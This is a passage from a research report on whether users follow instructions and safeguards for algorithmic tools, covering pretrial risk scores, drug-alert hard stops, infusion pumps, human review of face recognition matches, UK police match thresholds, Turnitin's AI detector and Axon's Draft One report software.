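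Judges gave DeMichele and colleagues similar arguments. In domestic violence cases, several wanted the police report and the victim's statement before following a recommendation. Others asked whether factors that predicted risk in one place would also predict it in theirs. "We need the validation process to use local data," one of them said. Both requests are reasonable, and the second resembles the advice vendors give hospitals.

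Virginia's manual lets officers override a recommendation if they justify it in writing, but the state limits overrides to 15 per cent of recommendations. Officers can get round this limit by leaving the recommendation in place and describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report to the judge. This can influence the decision without counting as an override, so official override rates may understate how often staff disagree with a tool.

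Fear of blame came up in both Riley's and Esthappan's interviews. One officer recommended against bail for people charged with rape, regardless of the tool's recommendation, in case they attacked someone else after release. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," the officer said. Another agency printed a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation came from a computer and was not the staff's opinion, because prosecutors had blamed officers for the recommendations.

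Judges in one county described a newspaper rule, which one of them defined as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow". Esthappan found that judges cited the score when it protected them from blame and disregarded it when it did not. Officers were therefore passing responsibility to judges, and some judges were passing it to the tool. More accurate scores would not change this much, because caution would still be safer for both groups.

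### When nobody checks

In Virginia, jail staff have to bring defendants to their interviews with pretrial officers. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff sometimes reported that a defendant had declined the interview to save themselves the trouble. Without an interview there is no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate. One pretrial manager raised the problem with the sheriff but concluded that little could be done, partly because the sheriff's office was too far from the jail for supervisors to oversee daily work there.

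Officers can also change the answers that produce a score. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer would return to the questions on employment and drug use to "play with it and change it to see where it falls". Sometimes the officer kept the more favourable answer if it seemed legitimate. Riley calls this an override too, but unlike when an officer openly rejects a recommendation, the judge sees a score that looks as if the officer had followed the manual.

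Even visible departures may have few consequences. One officer overrode so many recommendations that the state questioned him, but it never sanctioned him.

People are more likely to follow the part of an instruction that someone can check. DeMichele and colleagues cite earlier research in which probation officers completed risk assessments as required but rarely used the scores to decide how to supervise people. A manager can easily see whether the form is in the file, but not whether it affected the officer's decision.

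### Carelessness or repair

One common explanation for these departures is that users are careless and take shortcuts or never learn the rules. Another is that they are fixing a tool whose makers don't know the local conditions.

The clearest example in this evidence of users correcting a tool's harm comes from the University of California, San Francisco. Clinicians there examined a scheduling tool that predicted which patients would miss appointments, using information such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The software double-booked those patients' slots, so if both patients turned up, each got less time. After identifying this harm, the health system instead offered flexible appointments, video visits and help with transport or childcare.

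Few of the court examples are as convincing. Riley found that officers who share a concern about drug addiction may respond differently, one recommending jail and another release with counselling, and they can't both be correcting the tool's mistake. Judges also tend to overrate their own corrections. One told DeMichele and colleagues that judges are right 50 per cent of the time, the tool 60 per cent, and the two together about 80 per cent. No data supported these numbers, and in the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, most judges made less accurate decisions when they overrode the algorithm.

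A person can know a great deal about a defendant or a hospital ward and still make worse predictions than the tool. The view that users repair a tool's shortcomings by departing from instructions is therefore most persuasive when someone has checked the results, as Epic expects hospitals to do before they choose a threshold.

The officer who recommended against bail to avoid blame knew what the tool advised and did not argue that it was wrong about the defendant, so the officer was neither being careless nor trying to correct an error. Such self-protection may be harder to change than ignorance, because it is a sensible response to how colleagues and the press treat mistakes.

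### What training could change

Training could clarify whether Virginia's threshold for employment is 20 or 30 hours. It could also teach the judges how the PSA works and how often it is wrong, as they requested, and tell hospital staff which AI tools they may use.

Training would do less about the question on drug history, because the state would first have to decide how far back officers should look. It also wouldn't give a judge more than five minutes per case, give a nurse an approved tool that does the job, or stop a newspaper from blaming an officer for a release. Some officers may even use what they learn about the rules to work around them, as with Virginia's 15 per cent limit.

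Small hospitals need skilled people or outside help more than reminders to test. Nong suggested that this help could be modelled on the regional centres that once helped medical facilities adopt electronic records.

Closer supervision could reduce some departures that training can't. In Kentucky, staff in state-run call centres calculate PSA scores, which makes it easier to train them and check their work. But Kentucky's pretrial officers also write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and Riley argues that these reports give them ample opportunity to steer a judge away from the recommendation.

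### Reasons that people may not give

People who agree to an interview may be more conscientious than those who refuse. Riley began with places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations, and later spoke to staff from 22 of Virginia's 35 agencies. Hospitals that didn't answer the 2024 survey, about half of those eligible, may also test less than those that did. The researchers weighted the answers for size, location and similar characteristics, but weighting can't correct for how much hospital staff care about testing.

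Employees also have reason to hide breaches. The officer who admitted adjusting answers is believable because the admission was embarrassing, but one officer's admission doesn't show how many others do the same. The accusation against jail staff came from pretrial workers, who depend on jail staff and were frustrated with them. The wording of a question may also affect the answers. Wolters Kluwer cites another survey in which 58 per cent of frontline health staff had used free, generic AI tools for work in the past month, far more than the 17 per cent who admitted to using an "unauthorized" one. Some of the free tools may have been approved, but people may also be more willing to admit using a tool when it is described as free rather than unauthorized.

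Judges may unintentionally misreport how often they follow a tool's recommendations and why they depart from them. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 per cent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a tool's recommendations. In the south-eastern county discussed earlier, decisions matched the recommendation in only 53 per cent of cases. The two figures measure different things in different places, and "often" is vague, but they are a reason not to treat judges' own estimates as override rates. If judges decide mostly by intuition, as DeMichele and colleagues suppose, they may have thought of the reasons they give in interviews only after deciding.

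Watching people work can correct some of this. Riley discovered the disagreement over working hours only by visiting the office. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia said in an interview that she set aside low scores in cases involving high-capacity gun magazines. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a defence lawyer who was citing a low score and order a man detained because of such a magazine. But observers miss things too, and interviews probably undercount departures caused by inattention, because users can't report ignoring a warning they never noticed.

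## Experiments on written warnings, human checks and enforced limits

An experiment can measure a warning's effect even on people who never noticed it. Throughout the field evidence, organisations that follow instructions differ from the rest in other ways. The hospitals most likely to test their prediction models, for example, tend to be richer, so if their patients do better, the money may be the reason. Researchers can also deal with this problem in an experiment by choosing at random who gets a warning, so that the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

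Weaker methods seem to give more favourable results. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of software that warns clinicians as they prescribe. Alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies (89 per cent) but in 8 of the 13 randomised trials (62 per cent). The two groups of studies tested different alerts, which may explain some of the gap. But most non-randomised studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced an alert, and anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the result. Only 12 of the 56 accounted for the time of year.

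### Two alerts for dangerous drug pairs

Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause bleeding if a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Hospital ordering software usually warns about this pair, but it gives so many other warnings that doctors learn to ignore them. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tried a stronger measure, a near hard stop. According to Penn Medicine, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

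Strom's team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the near hard stop or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

A second trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested a milder alert for warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians had to respond to it before continuing. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2009), the alert prompted clinicians for a "reason for override". The comparison group saw a standard commercial alert that required no response.

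| | Near hard stop | Alert requiring a response |
|---|---|---|
| Drug ordered with warfarin | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Anti-inflammatory painkiller |
| Clinicians | 1,981 | 1,963 |
| Comparison group | Pharmacist's intervention | Passive alert |
| Desired response, new alert | 57.2% (111 of 194) | 25% (114 of 464) |
| Desired response, comparison group | 13.5% (20 of 148) | 28% (154 of 560) |

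The near hard stop made the desired response about four times as common. Clinicians still reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 alerts. Either the inconvenience deliberately built into overriding the alert was too small to deter them, or they had good reason to override it.

Penn Medicine reports that about 300 of its patients a year receive both warfarin and the antibiotic, and that this is sometimes justified, for instance in people with HIV. The near hard stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because the new alert seemed so clearly better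 that leaving any patients with the old system would be unethical.

If clinicians with the near hard stop had responded at the comparison group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders but caused four delays, or one for every 21 orders prevented. That might be worthwhile if the drug pair often causes serious bleeding, but the trial's main measure was what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. That measure also counted a dropped order as a success even if the patient needed the drug.

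The milder alert did no better than the passive one. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the milder alert (95 per cent confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The result is compatible with either a modest benefit or a considerable worsening. The difference between the two trials can't be attributed entirely to the strength of the block, because they involved different drugs and comparison groups.

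The second trial is still evidence against a popular compromise between a manual and a block, in which users have to click or type something before they continue. Clearview's platform shows its terms at login, and many products ask users to tick a box. Requiring judges to write down their reasons before overriding a risk score might not change many decisions either, though the reasons would be useful to researchers.

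### Hard stops and the ways round them

Researchers at Yale later reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in health records. They counted something as a hard stop only if the user couldn't proceed at all or needed a third party's permission. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, which users can pass by entering a reason. Hard stops worked better in three. In the fourth, which reminded staff to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds worked better than no alert, but neither worked better than the other.

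None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of alert harmed patients. That is a serious gap given Strom's experience, because a stronger block is likely to prevent more good orders as well as more bad ones.

Users also found ways round the blocks. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note. The share of notes with this information did not rise, and doctors said they avoided the template. In another study, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the level that triggered the block. A third hospital made a pain assessment compulsory, and many staff took the quickest route through it even when that produced contradictory records.

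Workarounds like these can leave a hospital worse off than a warning that everybody ignores. A doctor who types a false value to avoid a block corrupts a patient record that other staff and software rely on, which dismissing a warning does not do. The Virginia pretrial officer who adjusted answers about drug use to see where the score fell did much the same thing. The hospitals with better acceptance had involved users in the design, revised it several times and responded quickly to complaints, or had kept hard stops rare.

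Weaker alerts can work too. Bell and colleagues' review included 12 randomised trials of interruptive alerts, which demand a response, and 8 of them found better prescribing. In a trial published in *The Lancet* in 2024, intensive care units started using, at different times, a new set of alerts that the researchers had tailored to intensive care. With these alerts, clinicians gave fewer high-risk drug combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care. An alert's relevance may matter as much as its force, since a doctor who has learned that most alerts are useless has little reason to read the next one. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier review in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

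One pilot trial, which ran from August 2022 to April 2023, tested alerts that appeared when a doctor departed from a drug manufacturer's written instructions. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes how software at a large American health system compared orders for two newer blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, with the package label. The software checked for problems such as a missing reason for treatment, a dose unsuited to the patient's kidney function or an interaction with another drug.

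Prescribers changed the order after 34.2 per cent of the alerts. They were right to keep some of the other orders, because 16 of the 243 alerts (6.6 per cent) were false alarms caused by incomplete data. In most cases, though, the software had apparently identified a real departure from the label and alerted the prescriber at the moment of ordering, yet the order did not change. Off-label prescribing is sometimes right, so not all of these unchanged orders were mistakes. A detective who last saw Clearview's terms months ago has had a much weaker reminder than these prescribers had.

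### Dose limits on infusion pumps

A smart infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein and contains a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits chosen by the hospital. If a nurse selects the drug from the library and enters ten times the usual dose, the pump sounds an alarm or does not start. The nurse can also skip the library and enter a rate directly, but then the pump has no limit to apply. The built-in safeguard therefore works only if nurses follow the written instruction to use the library.

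In a controlled trial published in 2005, Rothschild and colleagues tested infusion pumps with dose warnings in heart surgery patients. The rate of serious medication errors did not differ significantly between periods when the warnings were on and periods when they were off. Nurses often bypassed the drug library that the warnings relied on, which is one likely reason for the result.

Nurses in newly equipped hospitals still often bypass the drug library. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* reports compliance of roughly 65 to 80 per cent in the first year, in line with earlier research, so between a fifth and a third of infusions have no dose limit. If the limits would prevent 40 per cent of serious errors when nurses always used them, they would prevent 28 per cent at 70 per cent compliance, and fewer if nurses tend to skip the library in emergencies, when mistakes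 are more likely. A trial would need many patients to detect an effect of that size reliably.

Anyone assessing a built-in safeguard needs to know how easily users can leave it off. The Washington County sheriff's office had a threshold available in Rekognition but set it so low that it had no effect.

### Asking a person to check a face

Many vendors and police forces rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Clearview, for example, asks customers to verify matches. Experiments show that people are good at recognising faces they know but poor at comparing two photographs of strangers. In standard tests, they get 20 to 30 per cent of pairs wrong.

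Choosing from a candidate list is even harder. White and colleagues gave people a photograph and eight candidates that an algorithm had selected because they resembled it. Fewer than 70 per cent of the answers were correct, and many errors were false matches between people of the same sex, age and race. Washington County's deputies had a similar task, with five candidates.

A person who sees the software's verdict first may be a less independent check on it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group's booklets had no verdicts. The other groups saw a label on each page, "same person" on green or "different people" on orange, and were told it came from a computer or from another human. Each pair had one label in half of these booklets and the opposite label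 in the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

| Label on the page | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns separate two ways a label might cause errors. Let *H* be the share of true pairs that people accept and *F* the share of false pairs they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), falls if people get worse at telling true pairs from false ones. The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], falls if people accept a weaker resemblance as a match.

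The labels had no clear effect on sensitivity, but they shifted the criterion. Volunteers who read "same person" apparently compared the faces as well as anyone else but required less resemblance to call them a match. An earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, in which case a reminder to look carefully might help. If Howard and colleagues are right, such a reminder would target attention when the problem is the criterion.

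A police officer reviewing a match is always in the position of the volunteers who read "same person". That label made people more likely to accept a false match, which is the error the review is supposed to catch. The effect was moderate. Volunteers accepted 25 per cent of the false pairs with that label and 19 per cent with no label, so most of these errors reflect the difficulty of the task. Even a warning that completely removed the bias would have left reviewers accepting about one false match in five.

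It made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a person, although volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people. The detectives who received Robert Williams's name from a trained state examiner may therefore have been no safer than if it had come straight from the software.

People rely more on face recognition software when the pictures are harder to judge. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) compared faces with and without masks and found that the algorithm swayed people more when the faces were masked. The detective in the St. Louis case was checking a match against a blurry picture of a masked man, and an independent check is most needed with pictures like that.

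### Telling people that the software makes mistakes

Two of the face experiments come close to testing a disclaimer. In one, Fysh and Bindemann showed people labels that were correct for 60 per cent of pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest, and told them to ignore the labels. People followed them anyway, scoring higher when the label was right and lower when it was wrong.

In the other experiment, 129 American volunteers learned beforehand, truthfully, that a simulated system would be right on 92.3 per cent of trials, much as a product label or a model card might tell them (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 2025). They saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and gave their own answer. They then saw the system's answer and could change theirs.

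With the system's help, average accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, but it would have reached 92.3 per cent if the volunteers had accepted every answer the system gave. They rejected many of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. When the system was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer of their own in 138 of 774 trials. They did so in a third of those trials when they had been guessing, but in only 7 per cent when they had felt sure.

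The system still helped far more often than it misled, with volunteers switching from a wrong answer to its correct one 1,513 times, so average accuracy improved. But human reviewers are there to catch the system's errors, and when the system was wrong, volunteers did worse after seeing its answer than before. Hua and colleagues can't say how much the accuracy notice helped, because everybody received it, but their results show that an honest notice was not enough to prevent that decline.

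Time pressure made people change their answers more often. It did not significantly increase how often they accepted the system's mistakes, but the system made only two mistakes in each timed block, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version of the study, which used easier faces, showed the same general pattern but did not reach statistical significance.

A better procedure might keep the examiner's judgment separate from the algorithm's. According to *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, an examiner could decide without seeing the algorithm's result, and a third party could then combine the two. Earlier research has found that statistically combining independent judgments can beat both the person and the software. This would take a police force more effort than a warning, but the software could enforce part of it by hiding the scores and ranking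 until the reviewer had recorded an opinion. The reviewer would still know that the software had picked the candidates, so the separation would be incomplete. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes the results of letting people and software interact as far from ideal, because a team gains only if the person corrects the software's errors and defers to the software when the person is wrong.

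### Giving a judge the risk score at random

The court data from New York do not show whether judges who agreed with a recommendation had used it. A randomised trial can test this by comparing a judge's decisions with and without the tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first such trial in a real court. Researchers gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation in randomly selected cases and withheld them in the others. Seeing the PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

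*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examines how the judge in the same trial chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in just over 30 per cent of cases. Agreement in the other cases doesn't show that the judge was following the tool, because the trial indicates that the judge would have made much the same decisions without it.

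The recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate either. The researchers also estimated that the PSA alone would generally have done worse than the judge. This conflicts with the finding from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The tools and courts differed, and the trial's only judge may have been a good one. The estimate for the PSA alone is also indirect, because the tool decided no cases by itself in the trial.

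Court databases also seldom show what the judge knew, a weakness that a later trial in Utah addressed. Judges there made the first decision about release from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that the file held the charges, the police statement of probable cause, the results of any criminal history search the judge chose to run and, for defendants in the PSA group, the PSA. Each defendant stayed in the same group for any later arrests. The researchers could see everything the judge saw, so they could rule out explanations such as a persuasive lawyer or a defendant's manner in court.

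Neither design tests whether judges obey a caution about how to use a score, like the ones Wisconsin attaches to COMPAS. A court could test this by randomly giving judges the score with the caution, the score alone or no score.

### Applying the results to police, courts and AI products

The drug trials involved simple rules that software can check. The ordering system has a record that a patient is on warfarin and that the doctor has just ordered the antibiotic. A face search vendor could enforce instructions about settings and image quality in much the same way, because its software can check a similarity score against a threshold or reject a picture in which the face is too small.

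Software can't easily check whether a detective has followed an instruction to corroborate a match, because the evidence is outside the system. A vendor could require the detective to describe the independent evidence before the system released a name, but this would resemble the compulsory chemotherapy field or the request for a reason in Strom's second trial. A detective in a hurry could write "matches description". Requiring a supervisor's approval would be closer to a true hard stop, but its effect would depend on how carefully the supervisor checked the evidence.

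Exceptions are also harder to define outside the pharmacy. Even an unusually clear rule against combining two drugs needed exceptions, because some patients needed both. A block on weak face matches would need an exception for missing children and perhaps for other cases, and the more situations the exception covers, the more people will use it.

The harm from a block would be harder to notice in policing. Strom's trial monitored patients and found the four delays within six months. If a strict threshold hid the right suspect, the detective would see an empty list and probably never learn what the search had missed. A police force that introduced a strict threshold would need to rerun a sample of solved cases to see how many correct matches the threshold had hidden.

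The face experiments apply to police work more directly, though most of the participants were untrained volunteers with nothing at stake. A detective can take longer and look at other evidence. Trained forensic examiners outperform novices, but Hua and colleagues note that professionals who have only experience of comparing faces may be no better than beginners. Officers who review matches in an ordinary police station are more likely to have that kind of experience than forensic training. The laboratory systems were also wrong far more often than London's live systems, so officers there get less practice at spotting mistakes than the volunteers did.

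The results are weaker evidence about AI that writes text. A face reviewer has only the two pictures that the software compared, and may be fooled by the same resemblance. A doctor approving an AI-written note was at the visit and may remember that nobody mentioned a drug that the note lists. The doctor's check could be much better than the volunteers' if the doctor reads the note soon after the visit. An instructor looking at a Turnitin score is more like the face reviewer, because nothing in the essay settles who wrote it, but the instructor can ask the student for drafts.

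A direct test in policing would be fairly cheap. The Michigan State Police could randomly send some local detectives its usual printed warning and others a form listing the kinds of evidence they need before an arrest. It could then compare the case files from both groups, including cases that ended without an arrest.

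## Safeguards moved into or out of the product

In September 2024 British police chiefs raised the match threshold for facial recognition searches of the Police National Database, and the next month they lowered it again. This episode is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial, but it shows how organisations react when a built-in safeguard starts to cause them problems. Few trials run long enough to show that. Turnitin and the carmaker Tesla have strengthened limits in their software where they had relied heavily on written advice. Axon, which supplies police forces, lets customers choose some of the limits in its software.

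### The laboratory's error figures

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory for the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, tested the database's Cognitec software on photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers searched for these people in a gallery of about 180,000 images, mostly custody photographs. The gallery held another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where anyone the software returned was therefore the wrong person.

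| Threshold | Right person returned, if in the gallery | Stranger returned, if not: all volunteers | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.80, the software returned a stranger almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. The ratio was much smaller at 0.70, but Black women were far worse off at that setting because the software returned a stranger in most of their searches. A police chief who wants to protect them should look at the number of errors rather than the ratio.

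In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90 per cent of the false results and lost only 1.6 percentage points of the correct ones. Real searches are harder, partly because police often have a still from a security camera or a doorbell, while the volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A poor picture can lower the right person's score, so a strict threshold is likely to hide more correct matches. The real gallery, at about 19 million images, is also roughly 100 times larger than the laboratory one, which gives strangers more chances to score highly.

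### Why the police lowered the threshold again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policing nationally. Police chiefs learned of the technology's bias in September 2024, and the NPCC ordered a threshold high enough to reduce it significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. At the Home Office's figure of about 25,000 searches a month, the number returning a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

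Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed the order. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database for the NPCC, said in a statement quoted by DESIblitz that the NPCC had not taken the decision to reverse it lightly and had done so to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

The forces probably lost some real suspects, but the fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't show how many, because those are the shares of searches that returned anybody, whether or not it was the right person. In the Scottish review described earlier, only about 2 per cent of searches ended in a positive match. If the rate was similar elsewhere, most of the results that disappeared contained nobody the police would have pursued.

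But losing even a small share of matches could matter. At a match rate of 2 per cent, 25,000 searches a month produce 500 positive matches, and if a threshold hid a fifth of them, the police would lose 100 good leads. The published extracts from the NPCC's documents contain no test of how many correct matches the higher threshold hid, so outsiders cannot judge whether the benefits of the lower threshold justified its extra errors. Pete Fussey, the criminologist quoted earlier, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

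### Relying on training and human checks

With the threshold back down, the police relied on people to catch the additional errors. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator looks at every possible match, and an investigating officer then reviews any that the operator confirms. The police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of these checks.

The Home Office described these checks as long-standing, so the police had replaced a built-in safeguard with a reminder of existing written ones. In November 2026 inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence.

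As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to Wilding and Boffey. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design" (APCC (2025)). Forces can report only the wrongful arrests they recognise, and the count leaves out people whom police questioned but did not arrest.

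No published evidence shows that the police departed from Cognitec's instructions, since the NPCC ordered the threshold and accounts of the reversal mention no setting recommended by the vendor. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports Cognitec's statement that later releases had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. The database was running version 5.5, released in 2020, although version 5.9 was already available. Keeping the old version would be a departure if Cognitec had told the Home Office to upgrade, but the company did not say it had done so.

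Outsiders learned about the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) complains that nobody told the ICO, the data protection regulator, about the bias until late November 2025, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Outsiders may not notice when someone lowers a threshold, because the public rules on how officers should treat a match can stay the same.

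The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. The Home Office has disclosed that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if their photograph is in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. According to the inspectorate figures cited earlier, 74 per cent of searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match. If those searches are comparable to the ones made before the 2024 order, officers were receiving possible matches more often than they did then.

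Bot Mutiny reports that in late 2026 the inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That month the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws and an independent watchdog. The Home Office had already bought a new algorithm, which it says "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Someone will still have to choose those settings and keep them if police forces complain again.

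### Turnitin's hidden scores

Turnitin warned instructors about low scores from its AI detector before it built a limit into the product. In May 2023, weeks after launching the detector, it began putting an asterisk beside any score under 20 per cent, because the detector wrongly flagged human writing more often in that range (THE Journal, *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks*, 2023). Instructors still saw the number and had to remember what the asterisk meant.

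On 8 July 2024, a date confirmed by the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide, Turnitin replaced scores from 1 to 19 per cent with an asterisk and stopped highlighting sentences in reports with those scores. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* gives the reason as "to reduce misinterpretation". An instructor who had never read the advice about low scores could no longer cite a score of 15 per cent from a new report against a student. Reports generated before the change may still show the old numbers, according to Turnitin.

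The limit also hides some real AI use. If a student pastes one AI-written paragraph into a ten-paragraph essay, the instructor sees the same asterisk as when the detector wrongly flags a student's own writing. The instructor can still tell that the detector flagged something, because a score of zero gets no asterisk.

Nobody appears to have compared misconduct allegations before and after the July 2024 change. It probably did little for students facing the most serious accusations, because those tend to involve high scores. The disputed essays at Adelphi and Australian Catholic University scored 100 and 84 per cent. Turnitin still shows scores like these and still relies on its written instruction that a score should not be the sole basis for action.

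Figures from Washington State University suggest that such an instruction can work badly. The university had its own rule against relying on a detector alone. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) reports that from 2023 to 2025, Washington State's review board dismissed 33 per cent of its AI cases because the detector result was the only supporting evidence. Staff had brought those cases despite the rule. The board protected the students, but only after they had faced a formal case.

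Washington State cancelled Turnitin's detector in February 2026. The University of Waterloo, Western University and the Australian National University had already stopped using it. Dropping the detector removed its correct results along with its mistakes. Instructors can still paste an essay into another company's detector, which could be worse than Turnitin's and doesn't have its asterisk.

### Draft One's optional safeguards

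Axon's Draft One uses a language model to draft a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, add what the microphone missed and sign a statement that they have reviewed it. If the officer skips these steps, an invented or misunderstood detail can end up in evidence, so Axon added several checks to the software.

| Safeguard | Default | How users can avoid it |
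|---|---|---|
| Blanks the officer must deal with before copying the text | On | Delete the blanks without adding anything |
| Signed statement that the officer has reviewed the draft | On | Sign without reading carefully |
| No drafts for felonies or incidents involving arrests | On | The agency switches off the limit |
| Absurd sentences planted in the draft | Off | The agency leaves the feature off |

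Axon says officers must fill in the blanks by hand, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that officers can quickly delete them instead. A blank may still make an officer look at that part of the draft, but it isn't proof that the officer read the rest.

The limit on serious cases is partly a training aid, meant to let officers get used to the software on easier reports first, according to Police Magazine. An agency that switches it off isn't going against Axon's instructions, because Axon offers the choice, but it loses protection in the cases where a mistake could do the most harm.

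The planted sentences are the best check of whether an officer has read the draft. The ACLU (2024) gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. In *Reporting Live*, an interview about the product, an Axon representative says the officer has to remove such errors before submitting the report. But agencies have to turn the feature on, and Axon's chief executive admitted to "generally getting not-great feedback" about it. Even where an agency uses it, an officer who skims the draft could spot the planted sentence and still miss a subtler mistake. EFF worries, for instance, that the software could treat a suspect's "yeah", meant only to show they were listening, as agreement or even a confession.

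EFF's July 2025 investigation, which used public records requests, reports that Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a software bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions. These safeguards were meant to stop officers from submitting drafts unread. The count covers only one known bug, so it doesn't show how often officers fail to read their reports.

Police supervisors could not make that estimate either. Draft One kept no copy of its original text, so nobody could compare the draft with the finished report. Its logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not whether the officer had changed anything. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports written with the software. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months because it required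 each one to include a disclosure sentence that it could search for.

Axon defends the missing drafts as a design choice. At a public roundtable, its product manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon director compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The comparison is weak because what an officer types in a word processor is the officer's own account, while a Draft One report mixes the officer's words with the software's. Saving the draft would let a court tell them apart. Axon also promotes the product as "auditable" because it logs each draft and sign-off. EFF asked Axon for further clarification and had received no reply when it published.

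Axon had better information than its customers. When the Frederick police struggled to find their AI-written reports, Axon said it tracked these internally, and it exported the data for them. Amazon was in much the same position with Rekognition's thresholds.

Axon has since changed its position on keeping drafts, at least as an option. Its *Draft One User Guide* now lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report". When EFF published its findings, California legislators were considering a bill to make agencies keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and the bill may have influenced Axon. A police chief with both versions could count how many drafts officers submit unchanged and check a sample of those against the recordings.

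### Tesla's 2023 recall

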